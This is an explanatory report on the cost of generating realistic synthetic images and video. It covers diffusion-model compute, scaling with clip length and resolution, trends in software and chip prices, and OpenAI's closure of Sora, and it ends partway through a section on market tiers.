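# Will realistic synthetic images and video keep getting cheaper to generate?

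## What it costs to generate an image or a video

Synthetic images and video are produced by computer models, usually from a written description. Most of these models today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several passes until an image or video appears. Cheaper generation lets more people use these tools. Wu, Min and colleagues (2026) warn in *JetDiffusion*, a paper on speeding up video models, that it may also make misleading content easier to create. Whether generation keeps getting cheaper depends on how much computing each image or video needs and on the price of that computing.

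### From noise to a picture

Older image generators made each picture in one pass through a neural network. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from variational autoencoders (2013), whose pictures were too smooth, to generative adversarial networks (2014), which made sharper pictures but trained unreliably, and then to the diffusion models of 2020. Diffusion models soon produced better images than their predecessors, but they needed tens to hundreds of passes for each one.

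A diffusion model learns from spoiled pictures. The technical report *Wan* (2025), on a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the recipe in one line:

x_t = t · x_1 + (1 − t) · x_0

Here x_1 is a real clip, x_0 is pure random noise, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all clip). During training, the network receives the mixture x_t and learns to predict x_1 − x_0, the direction from the noise to the clip. This is flow matching, a variant of diffusion. To generate a new clip, the program starts with fresh noise, runs the network to get a direction, moves the noise a short way in that direction, and repeats the process on the result. Each move is a denoising step. A single long step would produce a blur, because from heavy noise the network can only predict an average of the many clips compatible with that noise. Wan takes about 50 steps, and the image models measured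 in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) take 20 to 50.

Doing this on raw pixels is wasteful. A single 768 × 1280 frame has almost a million pixels, and Tselepi and colleagues note that early diffusion models processed the full picture at every step. Current models mostly work on a latent, a compressed form of the image or video, and a separate network called the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Wan's latent has an eighth of the clip's height and width and about a quarter of its frames. The main network then groups latent positions into two-by-two blocks, called tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels over four frames.

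The written prompt goes through a text encoder, and the result steers every pass. On its own that steering is weak, so many models add classifier-free guidance. At each step the program runs the network twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided direction = direction without prompt + w × (direction with prompt − direction without prompt)

Wu and colleagues set w to 5 when they ran the unmodified Wan2.1. The doubling matters for cost because 50 steps now take 100 passes.

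*Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the time to generate one output into encoding the prompt, running all the network passes, decoding, and any delay from data transfer and coordination. Unless the passes have been sped up, they take far more time than the other steps. Wu and colleagues estimate that one pass of the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 takes 32.6 seconds on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, the hundred passes for a 77-frame video, which lasts just under five seconds, take 3,260 seconds, or 54 minutes. A separate estimate puts the whole job at 3,177 seconds, with 4.9 seconds spent outside the passes.

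### Why a video costs so much more than an image

On a long clip, attention takes more computation than any other operation within a pass. It compares every piece with itself and every other piece, which is how the model keeps a face the same from the first frame to the last. Four pieces require 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons and eight require 64, so doubling the number of pieces quadruples the comparisons. Most of the other layers process each piece separately, so their computation only doubles.

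One frame of 768 × 1280 pixels becomes 48 × 80 = 3,840 pieces. For video, Wan compresses the first frame alone and the rest in groups of four, so 81 frames fill 1 + 80/4 = 21 time positions, as *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) calculates. The whole video is then 21 × 3,840 = 80,640 pieces, close to the 80,000 that *Compact Attention* (2025) reports for the same model and frame size.

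Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, published operation counts for the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Putting these piece counts into their formulas gives roughly the following, with the text encoder and decoder left out:

| Output | Pieces | Comparisons in one attention layer | Total work (one frame = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, 768 × 1280 | 3,840 | 15 million | 1 |
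| 81 frames (5 seconds), 768 × 1280 | 80,640 | 6.5 billion | 106 |
| 161 frames (10 seconds), 768 × 1280 | 157,440 | 25 billion | 373 |
| 81 frames (5 seconds), 1536 × 2560 | 322,560 | 104 billion | 1,495 |

The five-second clip has 21 times as many pieces as the single frame, so it requires 441 times as many comparisons between pieces and about 106 times as much computation overall. These comparisons account for a fifth of the computation for the frame and five-sixths for the clip.

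Delavande and colleagues' rule of thumb is that doubling a clip's duration, or the width or height of its picture, multiplies the computing by about four, and doubling both width and height multiplies it by about sixteen. The factors in the table are a little lower, at 3.5 and 14, because computing in the other layers grows more slowly. When they timed the model on an H100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, at various lengths and resolutions, the results differed from their formulas' predictions by 10 to 14 percent on average. Because computing grows faster than duration, a ten-second clip takes about 1.8 times as much computing per second of video as a five-second clip from the same model. Prices per second are therefore comparable only between clips of similar length and resolution.

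Electricity use is a check on these sums because it closely tracks processor time when the processor runs near full power. Chung and colleagues found that generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, roughly 10 to 100 times as much as an image. Delavande and colleagues put the ratio at about 30, though they took their image figure from earlier work on other models. Model size is only a partial guide to energy use. In Chung and colleagues' tests, an image model with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps while the larger model ran 28.

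The steep growth with resolution occurs because each piece covers the same small patch of the picture, which is a design choice. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Pixels*, retrained Wan2.1 to work directly on pixels in patches of adjustable size. Their model can double the height and width of a frame without using more pieces per frame, but it gives up Wan's compression over time, so a clip of a given length starts out with more pieces.

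The processor also makes a large difference, and one that costs more per hour can easily cost less per clip. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of 56 minutes for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 to generate about five seconds of 720p video (frames roughly 720 pixels high) on an A100, an Nvidia processor from 2020. Delavande and colleagues measured 31 minutes on an H100, and Wu and colleagues measured 8 minutes on the much newer GB300.

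### What one usable second costs

Processor time turns into money through a rental price. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processor, and the cost of video then works out as:

cost per usable second = (processor-seconds per clip × price per GPU-hour ÷ 3,600) ÷ (clip length × share of clips good enough to keep)

As an invented example, if a five-second clip takes 1,800 seconds of GPU time, a GPU rents for $2 an hour, and one clip in four is worth keeping, each clip costs 1,800 × $2 ÷ 3,600 = $1.00 and each usable second costs $1.00 ÷ (5 × 0.25) = $0.80. If better software then cuts the GPU time to 18 seconds while the rent doubles to $4 an hour, a clip costs $0.02 and a usable second costs $0.016. Because cost is proportional to both GPU time and rent, a hundredfold cut in one far outweighs a doubling of the other.

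For a still image, the formula leaves out clip length and gives the cost per usable image. Processor-seconds include the time of every processor in use, so eight processors running for one minute use 480 processor-seconds. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that a shorter wait on more devices is not evidence of better efficiency. The formula also assumes the processor is busy for every second paid for, so it underestimates the cost for any service with idle periods.

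The share of clips worth keeping is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. RightsTech's *How do AI models generate videos?* (2025) describes a casual user's results as hit or miss, with "another pass or 10" before the clip is more or less right. Taken literally, that puts the share between one in two and one in eleven. This range is based on an impression rather than a count, and it reflects whether the clip matches the request as much as whether it looks real. The share still belongs in the formula, because a model that takes twice as long per clip but succeeds three times as often costs less per usable clip.

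### Which cost, how realistic, and by when

The formula gives the compute cost, which is what the person or firm running the model spends on processor time for one output. A list price is what a company charges for one image or one second of video. It can be well above the compute cost, to cover profit and idle machines, or below it if the company is willing to lose money to win customers.

Outsiders can see little about the best-known services except their list prices. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and OpenAI publish almost nothing about how they built their leading image systems, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-2. The paper conjectures that these systems plan, check and redo an image over several rounds, which would multiply the processor time each image takes. It also describes a field split between diffusion models, models that produce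 an image piece by piece in sequence, and hybrids of the two. The cost formula applies to all of them, but the detailed evidence comes mostly from models with open weights, such as Wan, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

Training is a separate cost, which the developer pays before releasing the model. *Z-Image* (2025) describes an image model whose entire training took 314,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors and cost under $630,000, or about $2 per GPU-hour. Its fast version makes an image in less than a second on one such processor, which costs less than 0.06 cents at that rate. It would have to generate more than a billion images before the cost of running it matched the cost of training. People who download the trained model pay none of the training cost.

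A falling cost can also mean two things. Fixed-quality cost is the cost of output at one unchanging standard of realism, using whichever model reaches it most cheaply in a given year. Frontier cost is the cost of output from the best model available at the time. The two can move in opposite directions. Tselepi and colleagues found that parameter counts, memory needs and running times rose with each new generation of image models as developers pursued better pictures, but that trend is little evidence of what it costs today to match last year's quality.

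"Realistic" means that untrained viewers do little better than guessing when they try to tell the output from real pictures or footage, so they score close to 50 percent when half of what they see is real. Automatic scores such as VBench, a benchmark common in papers on faster video generation, don't measure this. VBench rates clips on 16 dimensions, such as smoothness of motion and consistency of the background. The short term runs to the end of 2028 and the medium term to about 2031.

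Some people think costs will keep falling because software savings will outweigh any rise in chip prices. Others think costs will level off or rise because processors have become more expensive to rent and buy, and the largest software savings can happen only once. A third view is that the market will divide, with basic realistic output getting steadily cheaper while output from the best models stays expensive or becomes more so.

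## The case that costs will keep falling

People who expect generation to keep getting cheaper start from two terms in the cost formula: the processor time each output takes and the price of that time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed that gains in hardware and in algorithms "multiply". They found that the number of operations needed to train a network to label pictures as accurately as AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over those years, so the two gains together would have cut the cost of that training by a factor of 44 × 11 = 484.

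For generation, the same reasoning gives:

next year's cost = this year's cost × change in the price of computing ÷ software gain

If better software tripled the output of each processor-hour every year while processor rents rose by 50 percent a year, the cost of each image or video would still halve annually (1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5). Rents would have to triple every year to keep that cost level. Software gains also reach users sooner than hardware gains, because a new chip takes years to design, make and install, whereas users can download a faster version of an open model the day it is released and run it on their existing processors.

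The claim is about the cost of a given level of quality, so it can hold even while the best models become more expensive. *Synthetic Perception* (2025), a paper on using generated images to help models interpret text, lists estimated prices from late 2024. An image from SDXL, which runs 50 denoising steps, cost about 2.2 cents, while FLUX.1-schnell reached the same quality in four steps for about 0.4 cents. Both prices are from the same date, so they don't show how fast costs fall each year.

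### Who expects this for images and video

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit long-range assumption about image costs in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, which asks when generating an image again on request would become cheaper than keeping it on disk. They hold the image model fixed (FLUX.1-dev, at 2,100 trillion operations per image) and assume that the price of computing speed falls 30 percent a year from 2025 to 2045, a rate they fitted to past data-centre processors. On their inputs, processors and electricity cost about 0.10 cents per image in 2025. At their rate this would fall to 0.035 cents in 2028 and 0.012 cents in 2031, before any saving from better software.

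The fall is steeper, at 41 percent a year, when Zheng and colleagues rate each chip at the lowest numerical precision it supports. Using that figure and also counting the switch to lower precision as a software gain would count the same saving twice. Both rates describe chip purchase prices, which can move differently from rental prices. The researchers also acknowledge that shocks could break the trend, and they mention that demand from AI has already raised memory prices.

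Nvidia, which sells the chips, makes a similar case for its new products. In September 2025, it presented the Rubin CPX processor, calling the design "cost-efficient" and listing high-quality generative video among its uses. The chief executive of Runway, a company that makes video models, called the chip "a major leap in performance", according to Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia introduces Rubin CPX GPU for long context AI* (2025). Neither statement gives a price per second of video. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts the cost per million tokens on a later system, Vera Rubin NVL72, at up to 35 times less than on its predecessor. That figure is a seller's best case, and it applies to AI agents that mostly process text.

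Video researchers emphasize software more. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop the video generator CausVid, told Scientific American (*AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*) that generating a video frame by frame limits each step to a small part of the total computing. Costs would then rise less steeply as clips get longer. According to the same article, costs would be "staggering" if every Disney+ user requested AI video on demand with near-term technology. This doesn't contradict Yin's point, because total spending can soar while each clip gets cheaper.

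Other sources report falling costs without measuring them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, states in a passage on deepfakes that "generation cost approaches zero", but gives no figure for the cost. In the Chinese trade press, TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* describes video prices dropping from yuan to hundredths of a yuan.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes many tools for making harmful fake content as "free or low-cost" but does not forecast what an image or video will cost. Its forecast is about AI models in general. It reports that training has become two to six times more efficient each year, based on evidence from language models, and that at the upper end models could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing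 by 2030. Those two figures do not match well, since a hundredfold saving over four years is about 3.2-fold a year, while sixfold a year would compound to roughly 1,300-fold.

### What happened to language-model prices

Nobody appears to have published how much cheaper image or video generation gets each year at a fixed level of realism. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the nearest estimate for vision, which is that the computing needed to train an image classifier halves every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That estimate covers only training, and classifiers label images rather than generate them. The case for falling costs therefore relies heavily on language models, whose prices researchers have tracked more closely.

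Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured what it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, in *The Price of Progress* (2026). They collected the lowest available price for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a price-tracking website. They used the research group Epoch AI's data on each model's scores and the number of tokens (here, word fragments) it processed during the test. They then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running the benchmark once. Price per token alone would be misleading, because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens.

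The largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The researchers removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it. They then fitted an equation of this form to the rest:

log(cost of one run) = a + b × score + c × time in years

The score is converted to a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. If c is −1.67, for example, each year's cost is e^−1.67 = 0.19 times the previous year's, a 5.3-fold fall.

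That was the rate on GPQA-Diamond, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the cost fell 11.7-fold a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test with data from only 19 models, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the confidence interval includes no fall at all.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should already keep their prices close to the cost of computing. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Epoch AI's estimate that computing hardware gets 30 percent cheaper a year explains a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4, and the researchers attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to software. Comparing the open models with the full sample then gives a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. Their results split as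 follows, with the yearly factors multiplying to the total apart from rounding:

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Cheaper chips | Better software | More competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 1.4× | 3.2× | 1.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 1.4× | 3.3× | 2.5× |

"Software" here means the part of the fall in cost that the other causes don't explain, so it includes better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones. The estimate also depends on excluding poor-value models. With every open model included, the GPQA-Diamond cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have produced. The large savings went to buyers who chose the best-value models, as anyone producing synthetic video in bulk has good reason to do.

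Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can happen at once. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times more.

A second dataset shows a slower decline. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted language models into three price tiers and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, or fell about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices followed no clear trend. The method probably understates the decline, because it does not hold quality constant and the tiers have fixed price limits. A model that becomes cheap enough therefore leaves its tier. Du also attributes the decline to software, and essentially none of it to cheaper hardware. A bigger problem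 for extrapolating the trend is that Du's index of quality per dollar rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5 percent over the following year.

Other researchers have measured the computing needed for training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months for a given level of performance, or falls roughly 2.8-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They assumed that capability follows

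C = k × log(training computing) + b

where b rises as training methods improve. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times a year. The choice of model family matters enormously, and the full range runs from 1 to 50 times.

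Cheaper training cuts the cost of running a model by a smaller factor. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the computing needed for each output grows with the square root of training computing. By that rule, a sixfold saving in training would make an equally capable model about 2.4 times (√6) cheaper to run, not far from the threefold software gain they found in prices.

### Whether image and video models will follow

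These yearly rates may not transfer to smaller models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models without improvements such as newer optimizers and activation functions, and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below a factor of 100.

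Most of the missing gain came from improvements whose benefits grow with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, to the Transformer, which relies on attention. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend extends to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to early Transformers cuts the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cuts it by a further factor of 3.7. Together these changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The result rests on a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only about 29 million parameters.

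For image and video models, this weakens the analogy in two ways. First, models such as Wan already use attention, so their developers cannot repeat the switch to it, the largest past change. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues show that the same series of modern language models improves by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Second, a developer with a small training budget should expect smaller gains; a hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year.

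The finding also suggests that software gains may depend on chips. If the largest gains appear only as training budgets grow, expensive chips could slow software progress as well as raise the cost of running each model.

Defenders can reply that "small" here refers to the computing used in training, and a model that is cheap to run may still have needed a lot of it. Training the fast image model Z-Image took 314,000 processor-hours. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed, that is about 10^23 operations, several times the 1.3 × 10^22 that the study uses for a typical notable language model in 2023. By this measure, Z-Image is already large enough to benefit from the gains that depend on scale.

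They can also point out that the study covers training, stops at 2023 and leaves out methods that save time without reducing the number of operations. Many savings in video come after training, when developers cut a finished model's denoising steps or simplify its attention. JetDiffusion and a similar project, TurboDiffusion, report using such methods to speed up versions of Wan a hundredfold or more. These savings are a good answer to the objection about scale, but they have different sources from those in language models, so the language-model rates are weak evidence of how long they will last. Software improvements also don't always multiply with one another. In the training experiments, the separate gains implied a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

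How fast costs fall also depends on the quality standard. In Gundlach and colleagues' price data, the cost of scoring in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of scoring in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A standard of realism that cheap models have already met may behave more like the lowest band, where the easy savings have already been made. Long, detailed video still takes far more computing than a single image, so its cost may have further to fall. Over five years, a 1.7-fold annual decline cuts the cost about 14-fold, while a fivefold annual decline cuts it more than 3,000-fold.

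## The case that costs will stop falling or rise

The opposing argument is that chips are scarce. Video takes far more computing than text or still images, and the firms that control the most chips have customers who pay well for other work. Better software may cut the chip time each clip needs, but the clip won't get cheaper if the value of chip time rises just as quickly. The main example is OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to close Sora, its video generator.

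### Why video is heavy

*Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video, gives the processor time for one clip as:

time = (α · S · ℓ² + β · S · ℓ + γ) × (speed of an H100 ÷ speed of the chip in use) × η

Here S is the number of denoising steps and ℓ is the number of pieces in the clip. The constants α, β and γ describe the model, and η is a correction the researchers fitted to a published energy estimate. The ℓ² term comes from attention and dominates for long or high-resolution clips. The formula follows work by Delavande and colleagues.

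Customers also keep asking for longer, higher-resolution clips. Before Sora closed, OpenAI's $20-a-month subscribers could make 15-second clips at 1280 × 720 pixels, while $200-a-month subscribers could make 25-second clips at 1920 × 1080, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If Sora divided video into pieces as Wan does, the larger clip had 3.75 times as many pieces and needed about 14 times as many comparisons between them. An increase like that can cancel a large saving from better software, so the average clip could get more expensive even while clips of a fixed size get cheaper.

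The formula gives weaker support to the claim that a clip of a given size will stop getting cheaper. It describes how cost rises with the size of the clip, but cost also depends on α, S and the speed of the chip, all of which can change. Delavande and colleagues found that time rises in proportion to the number of steps, with errors below 2 percent, so cutting 50 steps to 5 makes that part of the work ten times faster.

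How steeply computation grows with resolution depends on the model's design. When Song and colleagues doubled the height and width of a 21-frame clip, the number of operations rose 6.9-fold for an ordinary latent model but only 17 percent for their pixel-based one. But the pixel-based model started from a much higher base, so at the larger size it needed about as many operations as the latent model and took slightly longer, at 192 seconds against 176.

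### What a chip-hour could earn elsewhere

A stronger argument concerns opportunity cost, which is the income a firm gives up by using a chip for one job instead of another. For a firm that cannot get more chips, the cost of a clip is:

cost of a clip = GPU-hours per clip × the larger of (rent per GPU-hour, earnings per GPU-hour from the best other use)

Suppose a clip takes 40 minutes of GPU time and a GPU rents for $2 an hour. The rent comes to $1.33, so selling the clip for $3 looks profitable. If the same GPU could earn $10 an hour running a coding assistant, however, those 40 minutes were worth $6.67, and the firm is $3.67 worse off for having sold the clip. (These earnings are invented.)

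If chips were plentiful, firms would rent more of them until the extra ones earned little more than their rent. The gap between earnings and rent can last for as long as new data centres take to build. Meanwhile, firms bid against one another for the existing chips, which helps to explain why rents rose in 2026.

Some businesses already spend heavily on AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says its yearly spending on AI is about 30 percent of what it pays its employees. A firm that studies AI is not a typical customer, but few people would spend at that rate on short videos.

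OpenAI is still rationing computing power, even as it adds more. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman responded to a concern about stretched capacity by saying, "We're getting a lot more capacity!" After the shutdown, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He said that deciding how to divide it was becoming more painful. Better models attract more use, so demand can grow faster than supply for years.

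Progress in language models makes this worse for video. If a coding model becomes three times as efficient and the price of its output stays the same, each chip running it earns three times as much, and video must become three times as efficient just to keep its cost level. Competition usually lowers the price of the coding output too, which weakens the effect. The value of a chip-hour would also have to keep growing, and tripling every year for five years would take it from $2 to $486, which is implausible if chipmakers can increase supply at all. But if better video software cut the chip time per clip by only 20 percent a year, a 25 percent yearly rise in the value of chip time would stop the decline in cost (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The argument is therefore much stronger if most of the possible software savings for video have already been made.

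This argument also applies mainly to companies with better-paying customers waiting. Someone who runs an open model at home on a gaming card has no coding service to sell, and pays only for the card and electricity. Scarcity still affects them indirectly, because expensive chips and memory raise the price of their next card.

### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI previewed the first Sora model in February 2024. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, which OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described as more realistic and physically accurate than earlier systems. An app released with it let people make and share short videos and insert themselves into them. The app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

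Altman doubted early on that advertising could pay for Sora. He told Stratechery that many users were making memes for three friends and that there was "no ad model that can support the cost" of that, so some people would have to pay for what they generated. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable".

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney also planned to show selected Sora videos on Disney+ and become a major customer for OpenAI's other products, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. By then the public was losing interest. Sora's monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*.

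OpenAI announced the shutdown on 24 March 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quotes the reason in the company's statement, "As we focus and compute demand grows". The research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped video generation from its plans for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which other companies' software used to access Sora.

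The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, before announcing the closure. Spud was meant to power coding and business products. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarizes the Journal's report, the company also cancelled a planned successor to Sora.

The Disney deal ended with the app. A source told Axios that no money had ever changed hands. Accounts differ somewhat on how much warning Disney received. The Journal reported that Disney found out about an hour before the public did, according to 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*. Altman told an interviewer that Disney's former and current chief executives were warned before the decision, and that the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

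### Where the cost figures come from

Articles about the shutdown give two very different figures for what Sora cost OpenAI, $1 million a day and $15 million a day. The larger one comes from a Forbes calculation in late 2025, which Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* quotes at length. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time in total and that a GPU rented for just under $2 an hour:

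(40 ÷ 60) hours × $1.95 = $1.30 per clip

Forbes then took an estimate of 4.5 million app users and assumed that a quarter of them each posted ten videos a day:

4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 = 11.25 million clips a day

11.25 million × $1.30 = $14.6 million a day, or $5.3 billion a year

The calculation used no figures from OpenAI's accounts, but later articles repeated the result as if it were an observed figure. For example, Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* describes Sora as "reportedly burning $15 million a day in compute costs".

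The smaller figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which cited one unnamed person in reporting that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day" (quoted in Kotaku). Because a loss is net of revenue, the cost was at least somewhat higher. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* gives the app's lifetime revenue as $1.4 million to $2.1 million, or only $8,000 to $12,000 a day over the 175 days from launch to the shutdown announcement. But most of Sora's income came through ChatGPT subscriptions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that the Journal's source counted. It is also unclear whether the loss included staff or training costs.

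The two figures can be reconciled without changing the cost of a clip much. The Journal reported that daily users peaked at about 1 million and later fell below 500,000, far fewer than the 4.5 million in the Forbes calculation. The table below starts from Forbes's assumptions, which imply 2.5 clips per user per day, and changes them in turn. It treats the entire reported loss as computing cost.

| Users per day | Clips per user | Clips per day | Cost per clip | Cost per day |
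|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | 2.5 | 11.25 million | $1.30 | $14.6 million |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 2.5 million | $1.30 | $3.3 million |
| 500,000 | 2.5 | 1.25 million | $1.30 | $1.6 million |
| 500,000 | 1.5 | 750,000 | $1.30 | $1.0 million |
| 500,000 | 2.5 | 1.25 million | $0.80 | $1.0 million |

The number of users explains most of the gap. Forbes's 4.5 million looks like a count of everyone who had the app, whereas the Journal counted people who used it on a given day. Either fewer clips per user or a lower cost per clip would account for the remaining factor of 1.6. Forbes also counted only the videos people posted, although discarded attempts cost money too. Including them would raise the total, so some of the other assumptions may be further off than they look.

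The $1 million figure is probably closer to the truth for early 2026, because it fits the lower user numbers and came from someone who reportedly knew the business. It doesn't confirm the figure of $1.30 per clip, which remains an outsider's guess. Forbes found support for that guess in OpenAI's API price of $1 for a ten-second clip, assuming the price included no profit. But OpenAI could have been selling at a loss or at a profit, so the price doesn't show how much a clip cost to generate.

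Mathivanan's estimate of 40 minutes for a ten-second clip equals four minutes of GPU time per second of video. Delavande and colleagues measured about six minutes per second for the large version of Wan2.1 on an H100 with no special acceleration, so the estimate is reasonable for a model that nobody has sped up. With a hundredfold speed-up, like those reported for some versions of Wan, the same clip would cost 1.3 cents at the same GPU rental price.

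### Three explanations for the shutdown

If generation were simply too expensive, Sora's losses should have been large enough to force OpenAI to act. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* puts OpenAI's total loss in a single quarter of 2025 at $12 billion. A loss of $1 million a day, or about $91 million a quarter, would be less than 1 percent of that. On the Forbes estimate, Sora's share would be more than a tenth, so the argument that cost forced the decision depends heavily on which estimate is right.

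Freeing up chips was a better reason to close Sora than saving money. At $2 an hour, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 GPUs running around the clock, which is useful computing for a company that is turning work away. Altman's own summary was "It's always about compute." According to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, the Journal also concluded that OpenAI wanted to free computing for coding and business products, and that neither the bills nor the copyright disputes drove the decision. Heath (2026) likewise wrote in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that "the GPUs are better used elsewhere".

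Giving video away at scale was also expensive. The app's entire lifetime revenue would have covered about two days of the reported losses. If a clip costs $1.30 and three friends watch it, advertisers would have to pay 43 cents per view, or $433 per thousand views, just to cover the computing. At 1.3 cents a clip, they would have to pay $4.33 per thousand, which is far more plausible. Altman's remark about advertising was therefore fair at 2025 costs, but it would no longer hold if better software cut those costs enough.

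OpenAI also had motives for leaving the video market that had little to do with the cost of a clip. Brockman told Kantrowitz that Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from OpenAI's language models, and that developing both was very hard with limited computing. OpenAI kept its popular image generator, which shares its technology with the language models. Sora had also fallen behind, and its best version ranked 19th on a public leaderboard for video models when OpenAI decided to leave.

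The main counter-evidence is that xAI and Google "forged ahead" with video while OpenAI withdrew, as The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026. xAI and Google did so even though they also have language models competing for their chips.

OpenAI may not have given up on Sora. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, describes talks with a start-up whose founders include Peebles and the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The start-up would adapt Sora, sell it to film-makers and give OpenAI shares in return. The two sides had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights. A film-maker can pay far more for ten usable seconds of video than someone making a clip for friends, so Sora could be viable as a professional tool even though it cost too much to run as a free app.

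## The case that basic and top-quality generation will move apart in price

The market may split into two tiers if film-makers will pay prices that casual users refuse. On this third view, sellers and buyers spend each saving on longer clips, higher resolution, sound and larger models, so the best output stays expensive while output of any given quality gets cheaper, much as has happened with language models.

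According to 程 (2026), in *涨价与降价并存* ("Price rises and price cuts side by side"), studios and brand advertisers in the Chinese video market care far more about results than price, while online shops, local advertising agencies and producers of short serial dramas want large amounts of adequate footage.

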